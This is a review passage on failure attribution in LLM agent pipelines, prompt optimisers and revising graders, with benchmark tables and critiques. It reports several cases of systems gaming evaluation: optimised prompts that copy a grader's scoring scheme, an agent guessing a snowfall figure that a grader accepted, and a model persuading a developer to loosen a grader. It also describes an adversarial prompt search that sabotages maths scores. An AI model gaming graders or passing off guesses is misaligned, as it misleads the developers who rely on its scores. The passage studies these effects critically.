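| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | Injected | 7.5 (full benchmark) | 85.4% | 80.3% | DeFA, GLM-5.2 |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% | RCTA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

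RCTA, Zhang and colleagues' method, retrieves suspicious steps from the log and checks whether each error was already present in the instructions the agent received. When the model instead read the whole log at once, it found only 7.6% of the steps. The 51.1% for roles is only 10.8 points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task. LongRCA differs from Who&When in its tasks as well as its length, so length may not explain the whole drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also far from the strongest model of late 2026.

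The high scores in the middle row need more caution because the errors were injected, which can leave recognisable traces. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the first part of a successful run exactly, injects an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases where the injection turned success into failure. This yields 12,326 failures with a known cause.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces in the benchmark's two text systems that record the agent's reasoning. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step's reasoning, without seeing any other step, found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs. On one of these systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in only 56–59% of runs. In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error. Models fine-tuned on that system's labels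 scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. The scores of models without this training fell by at most nine points.

DeFA isn't trained on these labels, so nothing suggests that it relies on where the reasoning stops. But a method that does well on injected errors can still do badly on natural ones. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, a word classifier found 66% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones.

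Another benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can find and classify the errors in 148 long annotated traces. The best model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. The way of asking apparently matters more than the choice of model. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), newer frontier models that read a whole trace do no better than the 2025 ones, but judging each recorded operation separately against written criteria raised joint accuracy (location and type both correct) to about 62% on one half of the benchmark and 64% on the other.

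Whether a model is better at identifying the type of fault or the step where it occurred depends on how finely researchers divide the fault types. In the *VERSE* experiment, the model's first choice among broad classes of fault was right in 62% of 1,354 failures, but it was much less reliable at identifying the step. On Who&When Pro, which uses narrower categories, DeFA found the exact step in 80% of runs but the type of error in only 41%.

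### Replaying the run with a step changed

A model that only reads the log has to infer what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Other methods run the alternative. *DoVer* (2025) describes a "do-then-verify" procedure in which a model proposes a faulty step and writes a correction, and the system replays the run from that point to see whether the outcome changes. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on individual steps and scores each one's responsibility by its effect on the result. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, which makes no edits but ranks agents by their involvement in successful and failed runs, so it needs many runs instead of one.

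Replay requires careful record-keeping, so Luan and colleagues log every model reply and tool result. To replay a run, their program restarts the system and returns the logged results until it reaches the chosen step, then applies the correction and lets the rest run live. Starting from scratch reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and replaying up to the faulty step reproduced it 81% of the time. Logging can't remove the remaining variation, because the live part of the run can still go differently. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that had succeeded the first time.

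There is little direct evidence on whether replay locates errors better than reading the log does, and the results are mixed. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) compares the two on questions that need a chain of searches, each depending on the last. Its replay method corrected one search and kept the later evidence fixed. Both this method and a model reading the log located only 25–48% of failures at the second and third searches. For one type of fault deeper in the chain, replay with the later evidence fixed found 59%, while regenerating everything after the correction found only 14%. One suggested but untested explanation is that the regenerated steps overwrite the evidence. The samples were small, with as few as seven runs in one comparison.

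This is difficult partly because the two kinds of replay test different things. Keeping the later steps fixed tests whether a particular error explains the recorded failure, while regenerating them tests whether a change at that point would improve the outcome. Developers usually want to know whether a change would help, even if it isn't made where the original error happened.

Replay can also supply training data for a model that then finds failures just by reading the record of a run. The *AgenTracer* project labelled failures by replay and fault injection, then trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on them. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, so the model couldn't have done this by spotting signs of injected faults.

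### Is the prompt or the pipeline at fault?

A developer often needs to know whether a better prompt could help at all. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser built around that question. Claude Code runs the pipeline on training cases, records each step's output and sorts the failures into those that a prompt edit could fix and those that need a change to the pipeline's structure. It tries prompt edits first, and changes settings or adds steps only when prompt edits stop helping and the diagnosis points to a structural fault.

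In the first pass, simple rules flag steps that returned nothing and correct answers surrounded by extra text. For a retrieval step, they measure how many of the question's words appear in the retrieved text, so a page about Chevrolet engines could pass without mentioning the Big Block. When no other rule applies, the program tentatively attributes the failure to the final step, even though a working final step is likely to show errors made earlier. A Claude subagent then examines the failures more closely.

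On HotpotQA, the subagent found that some answers were too long and others were refusals. Adding a prompt rule for each problem raised validation accuracy with GPT-4.1-mini from 39% to 70%. FAPO then attributed the remaining failures to retrieval and judged that more prompt edits were unlikely to help.

Across six benchmarks and three models, FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, and its average lead over all 18 was 14.1 points. Most of that lead came from two benchmarks where FAPO changed the pipeline's structure. For HoVer, which tests claims against several Wikipedia articles, it added more searches and reached 80.3% accuracy with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 31.8% for GEPA. For IFBench, which tests whether a reply obeys exact constraints, it added code that enforces them. FAPO's average lead was 33.8 points on these two benchmarks and 4.3 points on the other four, which include AIME,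 where GEPA won all three comparisons.

GEPA can't change a pipeline's structure, so these results show that structural changes helped, but not whether the diagnosis did. Kassianik and colleagues report no version of FAPO without attribution. The only ablation they describe tests the phrase "standard NVD abstraction level" in a prompt for classifying software vulnerabilities, which added 2.9 points. They could test the diagnosis by comparing FAPO with an optimiser that can also add steps but decides when to do so without a diagnosis.

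The diagnosis also doesn't lead to the same decision every time. On IFBench with the small model Gemma 3-12B, FAPO's scores had a standard deviation of almost 29 points across trials. The researchers attribute such swings mainly to whether FAPO found a structural change in a given trial or kept editing prompts.

### Sending criticism to the right component

TextResNet addresses the problem in the Chevrolet example, where criticism reaches the wrong step or is too vague to use. Each step adds its output to a shared record instead of rewriting what came before, so the original evidence stays available. A model works backwards from the final answer and splits the criticism of each step into a local part, which that step could act on, and an upstream part, which concerns its input. If the fault is purely local, the earlier steps receive a stop signal indicating that their output was fine.

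A scheduler then decides which step's prompt to rewrite. If step *k* has collected ρₖ local criticisms since its last rewrite, the chance of choosing it is

P(k) = exp(ρₖ ÷ c) ÷ Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ ÷ c)

where *c* controls how strongly the choice favours the most criticised step. With *c* at 1 and three steps that have 3, 1 and 0 criticisms, the chances are 84%, 11% and 4%.

In the Chevrolet case, the optimiser gave the answering step no local criticism and told the step before it to cite exact engine names. It told the retriever to search for "Chevrolet Big Block heavy-duty engine". That search would find the right page, but only because it contains the answer, which the optimiser took from the answer key. The criticism reached the right step, but an edit that copied it would not help with the next question.

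Huang and colleagues tested the parts by adding them to TextGrad one at a time.

| Version | HotpotQA (F1) | BigCodeBench (tasks passed) |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7% |
| Plus a shared record | 32.2 | 36.1% |
| Plus dividing the criticism | 36.7 | 36.5% |
| Plus routing each part to its step | 37.7 | 36.7% |
| Plus the scheduler | 46.2 | 37.9% |

Routing added only one point on HotpotQA, while the scheduler added 8.5. The scheduler relies on the counts of local criticisms, so good attribution may well contribute to its gain, but the experiment doesn't separate that from the benefit of concentrating on a few steps. TextGrad is also a weak starting point, because it left the pipeline below the 33.9 it scored before any optimisation. DSPy, a rival optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples without routing any criticism, reached 44.9.

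Two tests give more direct evidence that the routing is accurate. When the researchers shuffled the first step's outputs between questions, TextResNet traced the final step's failure to its input in 96% of cases. But every case in that test had an upstream fault, so a program that always traced the failure to the input would have scored 100%. In a separate check, four annotators judged about 85% of TextResNet's criticisms to be specific and directed at the right step, compared with 25% of TextGrad's.

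### Does better attribution lead to better repair?

Luan and colleagues come closest to testing this. They tried to repair 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic model | 3 | 3.7% |
| Rerun after the system reflects on its own mistakes | 3 | 4.3% |
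| Rerun with no feedback | 3 | 6.9% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with advice on its symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

Asking the system to find its own mistakes worked no better than rerunning it. It had only its failed final output to go on, though, and might have done better with the trace. Some reruns also succeeded without fixing the original problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages the system retrieved didn't contain the data. On a plain rerun, the system guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the grader accepted it.

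Intervening at a step that a judge model had flagged as suspicious worked far better than intervening at a random one. But only the flagged step came with advice for the system, matched to the symptom, so the gain could come from finding the right place, from the advice or from both.

Other results suggest the same thing but don't settle it. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, and accuracy on test tasks was 6–15 points higher than with the program's normal procedure. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that causal attribution is necessary for reliable improvement, and their method beat ordinary refinement on complex retrieval tasks. Neither result shows how much worse the repairs would have been if the same system had received equally detailed advice about the wrong step.

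*DAAF* (2026) traces a failure to a specific editable part of an agent, then tries to repair it. On held-out telecom tasks, its first guess was right 80.7% of the time. Its repairs fixed 62.7% of failures and broke 3.2% of the tasks that had worked before. If the first two figures cover the same failures, at least 18% of them were diagnosed correctly but not fixed.

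## How often do model-suggested prompt edits improve results on new cases?

Prompt edits suggested by a model can raise scores on new cases by 20 or 30 points, but they can also have no effect or lower scores, depending mostly on the task. Edits tend to help when the prompt leaves out something the model needs to know, such as the answer format. On many other tasks, they are about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Nearly all the evidence comes from optimisers, which try many edits and keep the best.

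### GEPA's published gains

GEPA has the most favourable results. Agrawal and colleagues presented the optimiser at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and compared it with two main alternatives. These were GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model's weights rather than the prompt, and MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. The table gives test scores on six tasks. Only PUPA is new to this discussion. It tests a pipeline that has to get help from an outside model without passing on a user's private details.

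| Task | Qwen3-8B: seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: seed prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
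| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

With Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average, although GRPO won on AIME. GRPO used 24,000 pipeline runs per task. GEPA used an average of 3,936, mostly to validate candidate prompts. GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 in the table is about 7 points, and the lead of more than 10 points reported in the abstract holds only for some tasks. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen, its average rose by 9 points, so the edits didn't help only the model they were written for.

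HotpotQA and PUPA account for almost two-thirds of GPT-4.1 mini's total gain. On HotpotQA, FAPO got nearly the same gain with the same model just by adding rules against overlong answers and refusals. Much of GEPA's gain there may also have come from changes in the form of the answers.

The overall result held up when *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reran GEPA on the same six tasks and found average gains of about 11 points with each model.

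### Seventy-two runs on Claude Haiku

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result with Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-range model. They ran six optimisers three times each on four tasks. Each run used 20 training questions, tried about 100 prompts and returned one, which they scored on 100 held-out questions. Of the 72 final prompts, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt.

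| Task | Unoptimised prompt | Average of the six optimisers | Worst optimiser | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

HelpSteer2 was the exception, with gains from all six optimisers. In this task the model judges a response against a structured rubric and returns the result as JSON. Haiku can do this, but it writes prose unless the prompt asks for another format. The three best optimisers independently produced prompts that asked for JSON. The other tasks accept free text, and Haiku's default answers to them were already close to the best that any prompt produced.

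The title's comparison with a coin flip fits those three tasks, because about half of the results would fall below the baseline by chance if the edits had no real effect. Most of the average losses were also small, at a point or less, although one optimiser lost 3.8 points on WildBench. Zhang and colleagues blame the small training sets, because scores on 20 questions are too noisy to show which of 100 prompts is best.

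The six optimisers generate, mutate or recombine prompts and keep the ones that score well. None of them diagnoses failures as GEPA does, so these results are evidence about searching for prompts and only indirectly about explaining failures.

The results also varied by model. On Nova Lite, a cheaper Amazon model, five of the six optimisers lowered the HelpSteer2 score. Four of them raised the Feedback-Bench score, compared with only one on Haiku.

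Zhang and colleagues recommend a ten-minute check before paying for optimisation. The developer generates 10 to 20 varied prompts, scores them on 20 held-out questions, and optimises only if the best beats the current prompt by more than 2 points. This rule separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but four tasks are too few to establish a threshold, and chance alone could easily produce a 2-point gain. If the difference between two prompts typically varies by 10 points from question to question, the formula that Giummarra and colleagues use for lucky gains gives an apparent improvement of 4.8 points for the best of ten prompts that are no better than the current one.

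### Fixing one prompt at a time

A developer whose pipeline has several prompts would like to improve them separately. That works only if the best prompt for one step doesn't depend on the prompt at another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pipelines of two agents, in which the second works from the first one's output. They generated ten prompts for each agent and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. For each pair, they calculated how far its score departed from what the two prompts' separate effects would predict:

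interaction of prompts i and j = Ȳᵢⱼ − Ȳᵢ − Ȳⱼ + Ȳ

Here Ȳᵢⱼ is the pair's average score, Ȳᵢ and Ȳⱼ are each prompt's average across all its partners, and Ȳ is the overall average. If the overall average is 60 and the two prompts average 63 and 62, their separate effects are 3 and 2 points, so the pair's expected score is 65. If the pair scored 70, the interaction would be 5 points.

In all six combinations of task and model, the interactions were no larger than random variation would produce. They accounted for 0.2% to 2.2% of the total variation in scores. Prompts chosen separately scored at most 3.3 points lower than the best pair. With Haiku, HotpotQA showed the weakest interaction, although the researchers had expected it to show the strongest because its second agent builds on the first one's findings.

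This is encouraging for anyone who edits one prompt at a time, but 3.3 points is as large as many of the gains that optimisers report. The ten prompts also differed mainly in strategy, tone and structure, and the agents exchanged ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger interactions where agents pass structured data, share a database or work in a loop. The invoice pipeline passes structured data, so if a new prompt makes the model write "3 April" where the next program requires "2026-04-03", the program may reject a correct date.

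### What a reflector learned from failures

Zhou and Cheng provide more direct evidence on diagnosis by varying what the reflector is shown. The version shown only failures had the largest average gain, 8.0 points, based on a single search per dataset. The table shows where that gain came from.

| Dataset | Seed prompt | Final prompt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
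| LiveBench-Math | 34.0% | 67.7% | 64% | 8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 62.7% | 70.2% | 28% | 2% |
| IFBench | 30.0% | 32.3% | 16% | 19% |
| HotpotQA | 37.6% | 36.9% | none (same prompt) | none (same prompt) |
| GPQA (science) | 65.3% | 62.2% | 26% | 20% |

On GPQA, accuracy fell by 3.1 points with the new prompt. The share of wrong answers the prompt fixed was larger than the share of right answers it broke, but most answers had been right to begin with, so it broke more than it fixed. Eight of the nine versions of the optimiser replaced the seed prompt on GPQA. All eight new prompts raised the validation score, by 4.0 to 7.3 points, but scored below the seed prompt on the test set, some only slightly.

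The 33.7-point gain on LiveBench-Math may come partly from an instruction about answer format in the final prompt. Some multiple-choice questions ask the model to write the letter of its answer five times, as in "EEEEE", but the grader in this experiment required a single letter. The winning prompt tells the model to ignore the request and give one letter. Another version of the optimiser, which was given balanced numbers of failures and successes, noted the same mismatch in its prompt and gained 28.2 points. Three versions whose prompts told the model to repeat the letter when asked gained only 8.5 to 13.3 points.

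Zhou and Cheng suggest that learning from failures may have improved the model's reasoning procedures. Much of the gain seems more likely to come from adapting to the grader, though nobody has tested this by removing that rule from the prompt. One marked example is enough to show a reflector that the grader rejects "EEEEE", which it couldn't guess from a task description. The new prompt would give worse results to a person who really wanted the letter five times.

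### The same average without reading failures

Chen asked how much of GEPA's gain depends on reflection. The comparison program shows a model a few randomly chosen training examples, has it write prompts for the task, scores each prompt on validation questions and keeps the best, without examining any failures. Chen calls this demonstration-conditioned prompt search.

| Task (GPT-4.1 mini) | Unoptimised prompt | GEPA | Search without reflection |
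|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The simple search matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer pipeline runs, and with Qwen3-8B it came within half a point. This agrees with the experiments in which false error reports and wrong answer keys did surprisingly little harm. For most of these tasks, a capable model apparently needs only examples of the task and a way to tell which of its prompts is best.

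Reading failures may still help with multi-step retrieval and maths, where GEPA was ahead. On HotpotQA, though, the simple search reached 63.7 when Chen gave it six times as many runs, which closed most of the gap. The tie in the averages also depends on HoVer, where the simple search scored only 45.7 with 620 runs before Chen allowed it about 7,000, as many as GEPA had. With that first score, its average would have been 59.6. Most of these experiments were done only once, so a difference of a point or two means little.

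GEPA's prompts were three to five times as long as the simple search's. Its PUPA prompt had 6,074 characters and included special cases, drawn from training traces, that didn't suit the test examples. The simple search's PUPA prompt had 1,459 characters and scored 4 points higher. A developer who adds a rule for each failure may also be building a long prompt with rules that don't suit new cases.

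The audit also shows how misleading a validation score can be. On IFBench, the simple search's best prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test set. Chen attributes such gaps to small validation sets and to luck in which prompt wins. But luck can't plausibly explain a 45-point gap, so the validation questions were probably easier than the test questions or different in kind. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the number of runs raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

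### Stronger models

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested reasoning models newer than GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-8B, which are both from 2025. They mainly used Qwen3.8-flash, with GPT-6 in some experiments. With Qwen3.8-flash, none of four kinds of optimiser significantly beat the unoptimised prompt on tasks in financial analysis, contract extraction and maths. GEPA raised the financial task score by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.007 by which repeated scores varied on the same day.

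One search started by adding rules meant to compensate for weaknesses listed in a plausible profile of the model. It averaged 0.31 on the financial task, against 0.67 for the unedited prompt, because several runs fell to near the lowest possible score.

Yang and Li explain the results with three reasons why a model might have room to improve. It may lack knowledge or ability, it may lack space to write its answer, or the prompt may not state the required format and procedure clearly. They argue that a prompt edit can help only with the third problem. On 190 difficult science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without finding an edit worth keeping. When they limited responses to 150 tokens, every method they tried scored near the minimum.

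The distinction is useful, but a prompt can sometimes work around a length limit. On MATH-500, GEPA did so by asking for only the final answer. A bigger concern is that the standard set-up had only 8 validation and 20 test examples, so the experiments on business tasks could easily have missed a moderate gain.

GEPA also produced one clear gain, raising GPT-6's financial score from 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt contained a section of style rules that reproduced parts of the grader's scoring scheme, which GEPA had inferred from the grader's feedback on failures. Removing that section lowered the score by 0.035, so about a quarter of the gain came from matching the scoring scheme. Yang and Li attribute the rest to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of the calculations. It seems that even a frontier model can benefit from being told how to do a particular task.

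In their experiments, the same prompt scored 87% on a set of science questions and 65% on the same questions two days later, apparently because the provider had changed how it served the model. A developer who compares this week's score for a new prompt with last week's score for the old one could mistake such a change for the effect of the edit.

### When examples are scarce

Singh (2026, *MAGE*) gave optimisers only 30 training problems from a hard set of arithmetic questions and tested the results on 50 others, using GPT-4o mini and five repeats. Prompts from GEPA, one of the optimisers, averaged 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt, 68.0% for a standard instruction to reason step by step, and 70.0% for a fixed prompt written for maths problems.

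Singh concludes that GEPA had fitted its prompts too closely to the 30 examples. But the size of the fall is doubtful. The experiment used a reimplementation of GEPA, and another passage of the paper gives the seed prompt's accuracy as about 33%, which would mean that GEPA hardly changed accuracy. The result for the fixed prompts is more believable because it doesn't depend on an optimiser. These prompts beat the seed prompt by 6 to 8 points without using any training examples, so it makes sense to try a standard instruction like these before asking a model to explain individual failures.

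### Which kinds of edit go with gains

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) looks for patterns in records of past optimisation runs. Its main analysis covers 2,095 prompt revisions made with the DSPy framework, across several models and 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity and irrelevant content. Gong and Wen then compared the change in accuracy between revisions that increased a feature and those that didn't.

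A simple comparison would mislead, because optimisers make different edits to different prompts. Gong and Wen therefore weighted each revision:

weight = P(edit) ÷ P(edit | starting prompt)

Each edit's weight is how common the edit was overall, divided by how likely it was given the prompt's length, the room for improvement and other recorded facts. An edit that was unusual for its starting point therefore counts for more, which makes the two groups more alike.

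Only two of 60 combinations of feature and task type survived correction for multiple tests. Both involved sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of a list of words. On these tasks, more irrelevant or redundant content was associated with a 6.0-point loss, and more advice to the model to monitor its own reasoning with a 6.2-point gain. Two more associations survived in a separate set of 15 tests on inserted phrases. Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" were associated with a 10.3-point loss on arithmetic, and requests to be brief or simple with an 8.3-point loss on logic.

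These data are observational, so they don't show that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add "make sure to" because a prompt is already performing badly, and it often changes several things at once. Accuracy on the arithmetic tasks also started at 97%, so it could fall much further than it could rise, and most of the loss came from one dataset. On the sequential tasks, the researchers used word count as a rough proxy for irrelevant content, but longer prompts were associated with gains. It is safest to treat these findings as a list of things to test, with "make sure to" rules near the top because developers add so many of them.

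### What a task needs for an edit to help

In the cases with the clearest gains, the models could already do the task, but their prompts hadn't told them to do it in the way the grader wanted. Haiku could write JSON, Qwen could give a single letter and GPT-6 could do the accounting. *APEX* (2026), which describes another optimiser, also reports the largest gains where a model has the relevant knowledge but hasn't been told to use it.

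A low score alone doesn't indicate that an edit will help. Gong and Wen found almost no correlation (0.05) between how far a prompt was from a perfect score and how much the next edit raised its score. A model may score 40% because the prompt doesn't specify the answer format or because the questions are too hard for it, and only the first problem is easy to fix.

Agrawal and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on format when they ran GEPA in reverse to find a harmful prompt. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its replies with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. Deleting the trivia would restore the score without improving the model's maths.

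Stronger models probably benefit less from such edits because they follow common conventions without being told. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's HotpotQA score by 31 points, but it produced no gain when Giummarra and colleagues ran it on the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. The relationship isn't simple, though. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which covers 141 optimisation runs on eight models, GEPA raised average accuracy on chess puzzles for six of the models. The best optimiser varied from model to model, and the weakest models stayed far behind despite some significant gains. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5's citation checking on 831 held-out cases, but not enough to match frontier models that used the default prompt.

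A model can't know a requirement that exists only in someone's head or in a grader's code. One example is whether "the invoice's date" means the issue date or the due date, so a rule specifying which one could help even the best model. An edit that asks the model to read the invoice more carefully would help much less.

### One manual fix compared with a search

All these averages are for the best prompts found by a search. Zhang and colleagues' optimisers tried about 100 prompts to produce each final one. In Zhou and Cheng's experiment, the reflector that saw only failures wrote up to five candidates per round, and the best validation score improved about once every ten rounds, or roughly once per 50 candidates. This rate somewhat understates the quality of the edits, because the program fully tested at most one candidate per round and later candidates had to beat a prompt that was already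 better than the seed prompt.

A developer who asks for one explanation and makes one edit does not select from several candidate prompts, as the optimisers do. If the developer reruns only the invoice that failed, they will not see whether the edit broke other cases. On GPQA, even the winning prompt broke a fifth of the answers that had been right. The optimisers' results therefore probably overstate how well a single manual fix would work on new cases.

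Unlike most optimisers, the developer knows what the output is for. Someone who knows that the accounts department wants issue dates can see that the prompt never mentions them, and can add the missing rule with some confidence whatever the model says about its mistake. None of these experiments measured how often such fixes succeed. These fixes may well do better than the average candidate in a search, particularly when the developer can confirm the missing requirement without relying on the model's explanation.

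## What happens when evaluations and agent instructions are rewritten to fit the explanation?

When a developer asks a model why it failed, its explanation may point to an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer rather than the prompt, and the developer may then change the evaluation. With an agent, the developer may turn the explanation into a permanent rule in a file that the agent reads before every task. Both changes outlast the original failure, because the developer uses the revised test to choose which later edits to keep, and the saved rule also applies to tasks that never had the problem.

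### When the test was wrong

Sometimes the test is at fault. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, checking their results against numerical answers from the specialists who had contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. The researchers reviewed these cases and consulted the specialists, whose solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. After the specialists corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of the disputed cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

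The specialists could settle the matter without relying on what Astra said about itself, because they could find the mistake in their own working. The answers were also hard to guess, so a flawed solution by Astra would have been very unlikely to match the corrected one.

The researchers had weaker grounds for another change to the answer key. After the final runs, they found two prompts that did not specify a convention, and they accepted the conventions the agents had used. This let the outputs influence the standard, although the paper discloses it and warns anyone who repeats the test. They did keep one problem that no agent solved and counted it as a failure, though it would have been easy to exclude because, by their own account, it involves some play on its wording.

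Faulty tests seem to be common in this field. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine the 250 questions from four physics benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 12. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

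An audit like this can also inflate a score. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the physicists excluded 86 of 202 questions as flawed, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. Dropping any 86 questions that had earned no credit would have raised it to about 82%, so the rise depends heavily on whether the physicists judged those questions correctly. They also didn't look for flaws in questions the model had passed. In a more even-handed audit, Ansari and colleagues had experts examine all 50 questions in a condensed matter theory benchmark, regardless of the model's answers. The experts repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61% to 87%.

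Failures are a good place to look for faulty tests, at least when the model is strong. In image classification, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42–48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images that appeared to be mislabeled. Bad labels still don't explain more than half of the errors, and a weaker model would presumably make more genuine mistakes.

### When the test was right

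The invoice pipeline illustrates the opposite danger. Suppose it returns the issue date for 170 of the 200 test invoices, the due date for 18 and some other wrong date for 12. When the developer asks about the 18, the model replies that "the invoice's date" could mean either date and that the grader is too strict. The developer changes the grader to accept both. The score rises from 85% to 94%, but the program still puts the same 18 wrong dates in the accounts.

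The next edit can make things worse. Suppose a new prompt makes the model better at finding a date but much worse at choosing the right one:

| Prompt | Issue date | Due date | Other | Score, original grader | Score, looser grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 170 | 18 | 12 | 85% | 94% |
| New | 130 | 62 | 8 | 65% | 96% |

An optimiser using the looser grader would choose the new prompt, and so would a developer who trusted the score.

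The model was right that the wording was ambiguous. But the accounts department had always wanted issue dates, so the ambiguity was a reason to rewrite the prompt and leave the grader alone. If the clerk had typed the wrong date for six of the invoices, correcting those entries would fix a real error, even if it also raised the score.

### Standards that shift as people read outputs

People also change their standards without a model prompting them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build graders for a program that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Two of them at first failed any output that broke their rule that every entity must be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

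Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They argue that people cannot settle all their criteria in advance, because they need criteria to grade outputs but also discover their criteria by grading. One participant had to decide whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet said "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it". Another marked an output as bad only because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

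The hashtag case looks like ordinary learning, because the participant hadn't considered the question before. The proper-noun case is harder to judge. Requiring "most" might reflect a better idea of what the output is for, or the participants might have lowered the standard to what the model could do. The study was small and didn't test whether the revised criteria were better. A developer can check by asking the people who use the output whether they would have accepted the weaker rule before anyone saw the results. Either way, the developer has to regrade the earlier outputs under the new rule, or the score will mix two standards.

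### Graders rewritten by models

Some developers use several models as judges and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric (the written grading criteria) is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a model can repair such a rubric by itself. Five judges from three companies scored outputs, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. It saw the judges' reasons but no human scores.

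Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on a set of news summaries, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses barely affected agreement among the judges, so the disputed clauses were probably ambiguous. On two other datasets, rewriting the disputed clauses had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

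The likely reason is that the editing model could detect that a clause had two readings but had no way to determine which one the human graders meant. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

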